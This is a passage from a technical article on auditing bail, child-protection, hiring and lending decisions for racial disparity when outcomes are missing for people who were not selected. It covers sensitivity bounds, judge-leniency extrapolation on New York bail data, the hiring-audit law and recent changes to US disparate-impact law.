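| 2.3 | 24% to 32% | 40% to 58% | 0 to 10 points |

The true multiples are 2 for white defendants and about 1.7 for Black defendants, so the third row contains the true Δ. The conclusion that judges disadvantaged Black defendants holds until Γ reaches about 2.3, which is called the breakdown value.

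Error rates are harder to bound when the audit uses many features, because the unknown outcomes appear in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, the release rate among future offenders is the number of them whom the decision-maker would release, divided by their total number. Calculating the largest numerator and the smallest denominator separately could combine incompatible assumptions about the same people. Rambachan and colleagues instead vary δ in both at once, and show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the highest and lowest possible rates.

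### Choosing and reporting the limit

Auditors can't determine the right limit from the data, so they have to get it from outside the model. Sometimes a related outcome is available for everyone. For example, a bank may know whether applicants, including those it refused, defaulted on a credit card elsewhere. Suppose 5% of refused applicants defaulted on a card, and that card and loan outcomes differ for 10% of approved applicants. If they would differ equally often among refused applicants, between 5% and 15% of those applicants would have defaulted on the loan. Random assignment of cases to decision-makers can also provide limits.

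Otherwise the auditor has to rely on knowledge of the field. Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity model and similar methods require a limit on how much hidden information affected past decisions. Rambachan and colleagues argue that experts can more easily judge a limit on outcomes. A loan officer may have a reasonable idea of how much worse refused applicants would have done, but little idea of how an unrecorded trait changed the odds of refusal. Limits of the kind Rosenbaum's model uses can also be translated into values of Γ.

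Their Australian bank study covered 372,346 applications, about a third of which led to a loan. Assuming unconfoundedness (that similar applicants with and without loans are equally likely to default), the benchmark credit score's average squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. The breakdown value was 1.69, meaning the difference could disappear only if applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with loans.

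Whether a breakdown value of 1.69 is reassuring depends on the outcome rate. At the bank, 2% of loans defaulted within five months. If similar applicants who received loans default at that rate, the breakdown value implies a default rate of 3.4% for an unfunded applicant, which seems plausible. In the bail example, a Γ of 2.3 implies that 92% of detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released. An auditor should therefore report the breakdown value both as a multiple and as the outcome rate it implies for each group.

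The lower limit matters too. In the bank study it was 1, which assumes that applicants without loans are no safer than similar applicants with loans. But some applicants turn down a bank's offer because a competitor made a better one, and they may well be safer. For police frisks, the multiples should mostly be below 1, because officers choose not to frisk people who seem harmless.

The measure used can also change the conclusion. When Rambachan and colleagues compared the score's ranking of applicants by risk, rather than its squared error, the two income groups were already almost equal under unconfoundedness.

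The auditor should choose the limits before calculating the disparity, then show the range of Δ for several values of Γ. The auditor should also try different limits for different groups, since past decision-makers may have had better hidden information about one group than another.

### Whether a better algorithm exists

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether another algorithm would be fairer without being less accurate, not the exact disparity. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no alternative is at least as accurate for each group, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. In a paper first posted in June 2026, Liu and colleagues work out what an auditor can learn about the frontier when some outcomes are missing.

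Without unconfoundedness, their results cover only the case where accuracy is the share of correct decisions and fairness is the gap in selection rates. That gap does not depend on outcomes, so only accuracy is uncertain. The missing outcomes could follow infinitely many patterns, but the auditor needs to check only the one most favourable to the current algorithm, in which all its decisions about people with missing outcomes are correct. If an alternative is more accurate for both groups under that pattern, it is also more accurate for both under every other pattern.

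Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 100 of them share a record for which the algorithm recommends detention. Past judges released 80 of those 100, and 60 of the 80 behaved well. An alternative algorithm that recommended release for all 100 would correct 60 mistakes and make 20 new ones. At worst, all 20 defendants whom the judges detained would have committed misconduct, adding 20 more mistakes. The alternative therefore makes at least 20 fewer mistakes in each group, and the gap in release rates stays the same. If the judges had released only 40 of the 100, and 30 had behaved well, the alternative might have made up to 40 more mistakes than the current algorithm, so we could not tell from the records which algorithm makes fewer.

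Liu and colleagues show how to search the alternatives that are at least as fair as the current algorithm for the one with the largest guaranteed improvement for both groups. If no alternative passes, that doesn't prove the current algorithm is on the frontier, because a better one may go undetected when outcomes are missing. The proof also requires some recorded outcomes of both kinds for every type of person, so it doesn't cover types of people whom past decision-makers never selected. As of October 2026, the method for taking sampling error into account, the software and the first applications were still in progress.

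If unconfoundedness holds, the auditor can estimate the frontier itself and use other measures of accuracy and fairness. Liu and colleagues provide an estimator in the doubly robust style and a test of the hypothesis that no better alternative exists. They prove that in large samples the test wrongly rejects this hypothesis no more often than the chosen error rate, such as 5%. The test gives each person a random weight, because otherwise its statistic would be too irregular for ordinary critical values. Two auditors with the same data could therefore get different results unless they agree on the random draws in advance.

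They consider unconfoundedness plausible when the past decisions came from a rule that used only recorded features and some deliberate randomness.

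## Correcting with randomly assigned decision-makers

Human decision-makers seldom rely only on recorded features, so unconfoundedness is usually hard to defend in an audit of past decisions. Random assignment can avoid the need for this assumption. If a rota determines which judge hears each case, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so any differences in how their released defendants behave come from whom each judge chose to release. Arnold and colleagues use those differences to estimate how defendants would have behaved if judges had released everyone.

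### Extrapolating to a release rate of one

If cases were randomly assigned and one judge released every defendant, the misconduct rate among the people that judge released would be the rate for the whole population. No real judge releases everyone, but some come closer than others. For each racial group, the auditor can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, fit a line through the points, and extend it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group.

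Suppose three judges have equal caseloads and equal numbers of white and Black defendants:

| Judge | White defendants released | Misconduct among them | Black defendants released | Misconduct among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 22.8% | 51% | 36% |
| B | 75% | 24.0% | 65% | 40% |
| C | 80% | 25.2% | 79% | 44% |

Judge B's figures come from the earlier example in which judges released 75% of white and 65% of Black defendants. Misconduct rises with leniency because the extra people a lenient judge releases are riskier.

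For white defendants, each 5 points of leniency adds 1.2 points of misconduct. Raising leniency from Judge C's 80% to 100% therefore adds 4.8 points, which gives a misconduct rate of 30%. For Black defendants, each 14 points of leniency adds 4 points of misconduct, so going from 79% to 100% adds 6 points and gives 50%. Both estimates equal the true rates in the example. The worst-case bounds from Judge B's records alone were 25 and 35 points wide.

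### From two averages to a disparity

An audit of the judges themselves lacks only the two groups' misconduct rates. Once the auditor has them, Arnold and colleagues' calculation amounts to reweighting the released defendants. Let μ be the group's misconduct rate and m the rate for everyone, here 40%. Each released defendant who behaved well counts as (1 − m) / (1 − μ) people, and each who committed misconduct counts as m / μ people. The weights are 0.86 and 1.33 for white defendants, and 1.2 and 0.8 for Black defendants. They give both groups the same overall mix of people who would commit misconduct if released and people who would not.

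Judge B released 75 of every 100 white defendants, of whom 57 behaved well and 18 did not, and 65 of every 100 Black defendants, of whom 39 behaved well and 26 did not. Applying the weights to these counts gives 72.9 for white defendants and 67.6 for Black defendants. The difference of 5.3 points is the true outcome-conditional disparity, Δ.

The same weights work for every judge on the rota:

| Judge | Raw gap in release rates | Corrected gap (Δ) |
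|---|---|---|
| A | 19 points | 13.7 points |
| B | 10 points | 5.3 points |
| C | 1 point | −2.7 points |
| Average | 10 points | 5.4 points |

Judge C releases Black defendants more often than white defendants with the same true outcome, even though the raw gap makes the judge look slightly harsher on Black defendants. The correction also differs from judge to judge, so subtracting a fixed amount from every raw gap would not work.

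### New York's judges

The 595,186 New York cases came before 268 judges, each of whom heard at least 100. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 34.6% of white and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. They use those rates to calculate the 4.2-point disparity mentioned earlier, which is part of a 6.8-point gap in release rates. Judges could have closed that disparity by releasing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

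Disparities varied widely between judges. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87% of the judges had a disparity against Black defendants, and the standard deviation across judges was 3.7 points. Judges with large disparities in the first half of their cases tended to have large ones in the second half too, so the differences were not just noise. Newly appointed judges and more lenient judges had smaller disparities. The estimates ranged from 1.0 point for property offences to 10.7 points for violent offences, although the latter is imprecise.

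Label error could still affect the result. If New York's police were more likely to rearrest Black offenders than white ones, the audit would understate the disparity. Arnold and colleagues found a similar disparity when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police. Missed court dates are also the narrower outcome that judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

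To find out what caused the disparity, they fitted a model in which each judge sees a noisy signal of a defendant's risk and releases people below some threshold. Among defendants whom judges only just released, the estimated chance of misconduct was 65% for white defendants and 58% for Black defendants. Judges therefore seem to have held Black defendants to a stricter standard. Black defendants' higher average risk also added to the disparity.

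A third factor, noisier signals for Black defendants, reduced the disparity. It led judges to rely more on the group's average risk, which was low enough for release. Unlike the 4.2-point estimate, this breakdown depends on the model's assumptions about how judges decide and how the noise is distributed.

### Auditing an algorithm

In an audit of an algorithm, the auditor can't compute E[T Y\*] from the records either. They therefore have to estimate four numbers, this average and the misconduct rate for each group, and can use the same extrapolation for all of them.

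Among the Black defendants each judge released in the example, the auditor counts those who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm would also release. Suppose they make up 18% of Judge A's released Black defendants, 20% of Judge B's and 22% of Judge C's. The line through these points reaches 25% at full release. Since 50% of Black defendants would commit misconduct, the algorithm would release half of these future offenders. If it recommends release for 65% of all Black defendants, it would release (65 − 25) / 50, or 80%, of those who would not commit misconduct.

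Arnold and colleagues applied this to an algorithm they built from the New York data. They trained gradient-boosted trees on released defendants, using 38 features of the charge, the criminal record and the defendant, but not race. They then set the cut-off so that the algorithm recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges had released.

The algorithm recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same true outcome, the disparity was 7.9 points, and it grew when the algorithm was stricter. For a simpler regression-based tool, modelled on one that many US courts use, the raw gap was 9.1 points and the disparity was 6.7.

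The extrapolated averages also show where the disparity lies. E[T Y\*] was 0.226 for white and 0.213 for Black defendants. Dividing by the misconduct rates of 0.346 and 0.436 gives recommended release rates among future offenders of about 65% and 49%, a gap of 16 points. Among harmless defendants the gap works out at only 2 or 3 points, and Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. An auditor who compared only harmless defendants, as some fairness criteria require, might have found no disparity. (Readers who check the working paper by Arnold and colleagues will find the difference in misconduct rates printed as 0.9 percentage points, a slip for 9.0.)

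### Removing the disparity from a risk score

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, moved from measuring disparities to removing them. They studied a linear risk score, which adds up a fixed number of points for each of 12 features, which include age, type of charge and past convictions but not race.

The disparity in a linear score is the sum of each feature's weight multiplied by the difference in that feature's average between Black and white defendants with the same true outcome. Suppose Black defendants are 8 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants with the same outcome, and the score adds 10 points of risk for a conviction. That feature then contributes 0.8 points to the disparity. Calculating these differences requires the average of the product of each feature and Y\*, which the auditor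 can again extrapolate across judges.

In 567,687 New York cases heard by 265 judges, Arnold and colleagues found that a conventional score, trained on released defendants, was 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same outcome. Nearly every feature added to this gap.

They removed the disparity by subtracting each feature's group difference from Black defendants' values before fitting the score. The new score also had a 12.1% lower average squared error than the conventional one, because they used the extrapolated averages to fit it to all defendants rather than only to released ones. That step alone reduced the error by about 12.5% and left the disparity almost unchanged, at 2.7 points. Removing the disparity then slightly increased the error.

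The subtraction uses race explicitly, so a court might treat the new score as disparate treatment even though it was designed to prevent disparate impact.

An auditor who wants the risk-conditional disparity could use the selection-corrected score in risk-adjusted regression instead of a model trained on released defendants. The score is fitted to the groups' extrapolated average misconduct rates and estimates each defendant's risk, which the averages alone do not. It would still use only the recorded features, so it would not reflect everything the judge knew.

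### Child protection in Michigan

Child protection agencies face the same missing-outcome problem, because they can see whether a child suffers further maltreatment at home only if the child stays there. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 200,000 reports of maltreatment in Michigan between 2008 and 2019. A hotline screener first decides whether a report deserves an investigation. If so, an investigator visits the family and decides whether to place the child in foster care. Screeners and investigators are both assigned to cases more or less at random.

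The extrapolation here is to a foster care placement rate of zero, because if a decision-maker's cases never led to placement, the outcome would be observed for every child in those cases. It doesn't have to go far, since most investigations end with the child at home and many investigators place very few children. In New York, by contrast, judges detained 27% of defendants.

Comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment, Baron and colleagues found that:

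- screeners sent reports about Black children for investigation 5 percentage points (8%) more often than reports about white children;
- investigators placed Black children in foster care 1.7 points (50%) more often than white children;
- over the whole process, reports about Black children were 1.1 points (55%) more likely to end in foster care.

Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of the overall disparity, so an audit of investigators alone would have missed part of it.

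Almost all of the disparity was among children who would face further maltreatment if left at home. Of these, 8.5% of the Black children and 4.5% of the white children went into foster care. Among the other children, the difference was small and statistically insignificant. The disparity could therefore mean that the agency protected white children too little, rather than removed too many Black children. Baron and colleagues lean towards this reading, partly because earlier research in Michigan found that children at risk of further maltreatment did better in foster care.

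The study measures maltreatment by whether a child is investigated again within six months. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily, some of the children the study counts as equally at risk may not be. The results were similar with a wide range of other measures, but those based on official reports could have the same problem.

Errors in recording race can distort the comparison too. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron and colleagues found that investigators' records of race differed from families' own descriptions for 8% to 9% of Black and white children. These errors hid about 24% of the disparity in foster care placements.

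### Comparisons on the same data

The New York and Michigan studies also ran simpler audits on the same records, which gives some idea of how much the correction matters:

| Audited decision | Simpler audit | Disparity in simpler audit | Disparity using random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York judges, release | Regression on every recorded feature | 5.2 points | 4.2 points |
| New York algorithm, recommended release | Released defendants only | 6.7 points | 7.9 points |
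| Michigan screeners, investigation | Regression with controls | 3.7 points | 5 points |
| Michigan investigators, foster care | Regression with controls | about 1 point | 1.7 points |

The simpler audits all found a disparity in the right direction, but one overstated its size and three understated it. An auditor without random assignment therefore can't assume that a simpler audit will always overstate the disparity or always understate it.

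The second row tests the effect of selective labels most directly, because the two audits differ only in whether they account for detained defendants. The uncorrected estimate was 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and Arnold and colleagues conclude that selection bias could have had little effect in this case. But New York's judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, and the bias could be much larger where past decision-makers were stricter. The error in Δ can also be small when the errors in its two parts are larger, as in the earlier two-cell example.

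None of the simpler audits in the table used a model to fill in missing outcomes, so the comparisons don't measure the error of a plug-in estimate or of risk-adjusted regression. An auditor with randomly assigned cases could measure that error by running both methods on the same records and comparing the results with the extrapolated disparity.

Simple comparisons did better at identifying which judges had the largest disparities. Across New York's judges, the raw and corrected gaps were strongly correlated. In simulations, Arnold and colleagues required the fifth of judges with the largest estimated disparities to equalise their release rates. Using raw gaps to choose the judges and set their targets cut the average disparity by 45%, compared with 36% using corrected gaps. Applying the raw-gap targets to every judge, however, overcorrected and left a disparity of nearly 2 percentage points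 against white defendants.

### Random assignment

The method fails if some judges get riskier defendants than others. New York's rota assigns defendants to judges roughly at random only within the same courtroom, shift, weekday and month. A judge who works nights in the Bronx may see different defendants from one who works days in Manhattan, so Arnold and colleagues compare judges who worked in the same place at the same time.

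They tested whether the rota assigned judges randomly by checking whether defendants' recorded features predicted their judge's leniency. The relationships were tiny. If assignment were random, imbalances at least this large would arise about 30% of the time for white defendants and 10% for Black defendants. The 10% figure is slightly concerning, but it is not strong evidence against random assignment. The test can't rule out differences in unrecorded features between defendants assigned to lenient judges and those assigned to strict ones.

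The adjustment for courtroom and shift also assumes that a given place and time raises or lowers every judge's release rate by the same amount. When Arnold and colleagues relaxed this assumption by analysing each borough separately and letting judges change over time, the estimated disparity stayed about the same, but the estimates became too imprecise to rule out a disparity of zero.

### No other effect of the judge

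This correction requires that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whether to release defendants. If lenient judges also gave defendants clearer instructions about when to return to court, fewer of their released defendants would miss a hearing, and the line would give too low a misconduct rate at full release.

No test can fully establish this condition, but it is plausible for bail. Bail judges make only one decision in a case, and other judges handle the trial and the sentence. The main worry is cash bail, since defendants who have paid may be keener to return to court to get their money back. Arnold and colleagues cite two studies that found no independent effect of the bail amount on defendants' outcomes. They also repeated the audit counting only unconditional release as the favourable decision, and found that disparate impact explained 3.2 points of a 5.8-point gap.

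The correction is harder to apply to hotline screeners in child protection, because a screener who sends more reports for investigation may also change what happens to children who stay at home. The investigation itself can reduce their risk, as Coston and colleagues found in Pennsylvania. In lending, a loan officer who both approves loans and sets their interest rates would affect repayment through both decisions.

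### Judges who disagree about who is risky

Many studies that use randomly assigned judges also assume monotonicity: a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. But judges often disagree about which defendants are dangerous, and some identify them more accurately than others. Formal tests on the New York data firmly reject monotonicity.

The extrapolation doesn't need it. Arnold and colleagues explain why with a simple model:

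misconduct rate among released = μ + ½ × λ × (release rate − 1)

Here λ measures how well a judge distinguishes good risks from bad. Suppose μ is 30% and two judges each release 75% of defendants. If λ is 0.40 for one and 0.56 for the other, the misconduct rates among the people they release are 25% and 23%, so the better judge's point is lower on the graph. Skill makes no difference when a judge releases everyone, so both judges' formulas give 30% at a release rate of 100%.

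If average skill is the same at every level of leniency, the points scatter around a straight line that ends at the correct value. If skill rises or falls steadily with leniency, the points scatter around a quadratic curve. The estimate can be wrong if skill changes abruptly among the most lenient judges, because neither shape would fit.

### How far the line has to reach

The remaining conditions concern the gap between the most lenient judges and a release rate of 100%. In the example, Judge C releases 79% of Black defendants, so the data don't cover release rates above 79%. Suppose the true curve bends upwards above that rate and ends at 55% instead of 50%, because the people whom every judge detains are especially dangerous. Judge B's true disparity would then be 2.4 points, less than half of the 5.3 that the straight line gives.

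New York has many lenient judges, some of whom release more than 90% of defendants after adjustment for place and time. The charges for which judges almost always deny bail, such as murder and arson, make up only about 0.8% of the cases. Even so, the shape of the curve made some difference:

| Shape | White misconduct rate | Black misconduct rate | Disparity, judges | Disparity, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
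| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points | 8.0 points |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points | 7.9 points |

The local linear version gives more weight to the judges with the highest release rates. Arnold and colleagues chose it as their main estimate because it assumes the least about the curve's shape and gives the smallest disparities.

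They also tested the extrapolation on a quantity whose true average they knew. They predicted every defendant's misconduct from recorded features, extrapolated to full release using only the predictions for released defendants, and compared the result with the average prediction for everyone. The 95% confidence interval included the correct figure for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This is encouraging, but because the predictions used only recorded features, the test can't show whether judges' private information would change the shape of the curve.

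An auditor who doesn't trust any of the curves can instead calculate worst-case bounds using only the lenient judges. These bounds are much narrower than those calculated from all the judges. In New York, the bounds on the average disparity are 2 and 9 points using judges with an 80% release rate, and 4 and 7 points using judges with a 90% release rate. Both ranges exclude zero, and neither depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve.

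## Reporting the audit and its use under discrimination law

Audit laws require much less than the corrected estimates described so far. New York City's law on hiring tools, one of the first of its kind in the United States, doesn't involve outcomes, and discrimination cases usually start from selection rates rather than outcomes. Outcomes become important later in a case, when the defendant tries to justify a disparity or the plaintiff proposes a fairer alternative.

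### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an auditor test them every year and to publish a summary. The auditor reports the share of each race and sex group that the tool selected or, if the tool scores candidates, the share that scored above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For example, a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the people selected did the job well.

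Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition.

The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and one audit used randomly generated scores. Comparing how often each group scores above the median is also a poor guide to how employers use scores. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median but have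 very different chances of an interview.

These audits don't need outcomes, but they do need each applicant's race and sex, and in 83% of them some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and another 50 applicants did not give their race. If all 50 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 40 in 150 to 90 in 150, depending on how many of the 50 the tool selected, and the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. It is extreme to assume that all these applicants belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% of the ratios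 could be below 0.8.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies would generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that this was only ever a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. Many developers of hiring software treat it as the legal definition of discrimination, although courts have found disparate impact at ratios above 0.8 and declined to find it at ratios below.

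The rule ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio of women's to men's hiring rates is 0.67 at both firms, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown an adverse impact on men. Even at the larger firm, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Courts therefore usually rely on tests of statistical significance, and some also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter.

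The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts favourable or unfavourable decisions. In the New York bail data, judges released 69.5% of Black and 76.7% of white defendants, a ratio of 0.91, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. That means they detained 30.5% of Black and 23.3% of white defendants, so Black defendants were 1.3 times as likely to be in jail before trial. Arnold and colleagues found disparate impact in these data despite the passing ratio.

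### Where outcomes enter a case

A disparate-impact employment case has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, usually by comparing selection rates. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less disparity.

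Outcomes matter in the second and third steps. To show that an aptitude test is job-related, an employer might compare employees' scores with their later performance, which Duke Power never did. But performance data exist only for the people the employer hired, so the comparison has selective labels. The third step is harder because an alternative test would select some people the employer turned down, and their performance would have to be estimated. A plaintiff who uses a model trained on current employees could overestimate or underestimate it.

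The same gap affects lending. Regulators and litigants mostly compare approval rates and interest rates, according to Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*. They argue that this overlooks differential validity, which occurs when a credit score predicts default more accurately for one group than for another. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan:

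| Out of 100 applicants in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 60 |
| Approved, and would repay | 54 | 42 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 6 | 18 |

The approval rates are equal, so the usual comparison shows no disparity. But the lender approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in group A and only 70% in group B. The lender can't see this, because its records don't contain the last row. They show only that group B's borrowers repay less often, so the lender might conclude that it was too lenient with group B.

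Caro and colleagues report that credit scores predict default less well for minority applicants, partly because those applicants' credit files often contain less information. They want regulators to treat the difference in accuracy as itself a disparity. The infra-marginality objection applies here too if the groups have different mixes of risk. The groups in the table are equally creditworthy overall, but a real lender would need outcomes for refused applicants to know whether that was true of its own applicants.

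### Disparate-impact law in December 2026

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact as far as possible, and they have largely abandoned it since. But an executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so the order's effect varies by field.

Disparate impact in employment has been part of the text of Title VII since 1991, and workers can still sue, but the federal government has changed its reading of the law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions based on race. Under the Office's reading, a disparity matters only as evidence of likely intentional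 discrimination, and employers need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs must show that the practice itself caused the disparity and produce specific evidence of an equally effective alternative.

Courts don't have to accept this reading. If they accepted it, the burden of producing outcome evidence would shift from employers to plaintiffs. An employer could defend a test without studying whether it predicts performance, while a plaintiff would need outcome evidence to prove that an alternative works equally well. The outcome-conditional disparity would also carry less weight, because it isn't a test for intent.

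The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official source, the Uniform Guidelines. The OPM, which manages federal hiring, has already removed them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the annual workforce reports that supply Local Law 144's race and sex categories, so New York City might have to define its own.

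The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether courts will agree with its interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The change mainly affects lending unrelated to housing, such as credit cards and car loans. Mortgage lenders still face claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states, including New Jersey, have their own disparate-impact rules, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

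The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed to repeal its own disparate-impact rules and leave the standard to the courts, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*. Repeal would not undo the 2015 ruling.

Federal protection against disparate impact has weakened most in bail and policing. The main federal basis for a disparate impact claim against a court or police force was the conditions on federal funding. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed its regulations barring recipients of federal funds from practices with a disparate impact, as McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025) describes. An audit like those of New York's judges and police can still inform policy, or support a claim where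 state law allows one, but it has a weaker basis in federal law than when Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2022.

The EU AI Act's accuracy requirement calls for data on outcomes, since no one can measure accuracy without them. But overall accuracy doesn't measure disparity between groups, so a system could meet the requirement while making most of its errors on one group.

### Testing against a tolerance

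With hundreds of thousands of cases, even a disparity of half a point can be statistically significant. A court or regulator is more likely to care whether the disparity exceeds some tolerable level. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) provide tests for this in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*. The auditor chooses the tolerance and the direction of the disparity in advance, then calculates a one-sided lower confidence limit, which the true disparity exceeds with, say, 95% confidence.

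Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and the standard error is 1 point, so the lower limit is about 1.6 points below the estimate:

- An estimate of 4 points gives a lower limit of 2.4, so the auditor can certify a violation.
- An estimate of 3 points gives a limit of 1.4. There is good evidence of a disparity, but not that it exceeds the tolerance.
- An estimate of 1 point gives a limit of zero, so the audit hasn't established any disparity in that direction.

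The last two results don't show that the decision-maker complied. For that, the auditor would need an upper confidence limit below 2 points.

Certification is designed to avoid false accusations, so it misses some real violations. Tang and colleagues offer more sensitive tests for early warnings, but these tests raise more false alarms. With their main settings and a large sample, the most sensitive test would flag about 13% of decision-makers whose disparity was exactly at the tolerance, compared with 5% for the certification test. Among decision-makers well within the tolerance, the most sensitive test would flag 5% and the certification test almost none. A regulator could reasonably use a warning to decide whom to investigate, but not as proof of a violation.

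These tests account for sampling error in data with real outcomes, but not for a biased risk model or selection on unobservables. When an audit uses predicted outcomes, the auditor should apply the certification test to the lowest disparity in the sensitivity range, not the central estimate.

### What a report should state

Gerchick and colleagues had trouble with basic facts as well as statistics. They could not find the date when the employer first used the tool in 86% of the audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Every report should therefore identify the version of the tool and the dates of the data, and should stay available after the next audit. An audit that uses predicted outcomes should also state:

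- which disparity it measures, with both parts of an outcome-conditional disparity or the gap at each level of a risk-conditional one;
- where the outcomes came from, how closely they match the true outcome, and what share of each group has one;
- how well the predictions match outcomes in each group, and which people that check leaves out;
- the uncorrected estimate, the correction, and the correction's main assumption in words that a judge or loan officer could dispute;
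- the range of disparities under weaker assumptions, and how wrong the main assumption would have to be to change the conclusion;
- the tolerance, who chose it and when, and whether the test was for certification or early warning.

The earlier example in which judges released 75% of white and 65% of Black defendants can serve as a model. Suppose the audit covered 20,000 defendants of each race and the auditor set a tolerance of 2 points in advance. The result could read:

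> Among defendants with the same true outcome, judges released white defendants 3 to 10 percentage points more often than Black defendants, on a weighted average. Judges released 75% of white and 65% of Black defendants, and court records show outcomes only for those released. The model's predictions matched those outcomes for both races, but we could not check them for detained defendants. The uncorrected estimate is 10 points. The range assumes that detained defendants were between one and two times as likely to commit misconduct as released defendants of the same race. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the bottom of the range is 2.2 points, above the 2-point tolerance. The disparity could be zero if detained defendants were 2.3 times as likely to commit misconduct, which would mean a rate of 92% among detained Black defendants. We cannot tell which race judges favoured among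 only the defendants who would commit misconduct, or among only those who would not.
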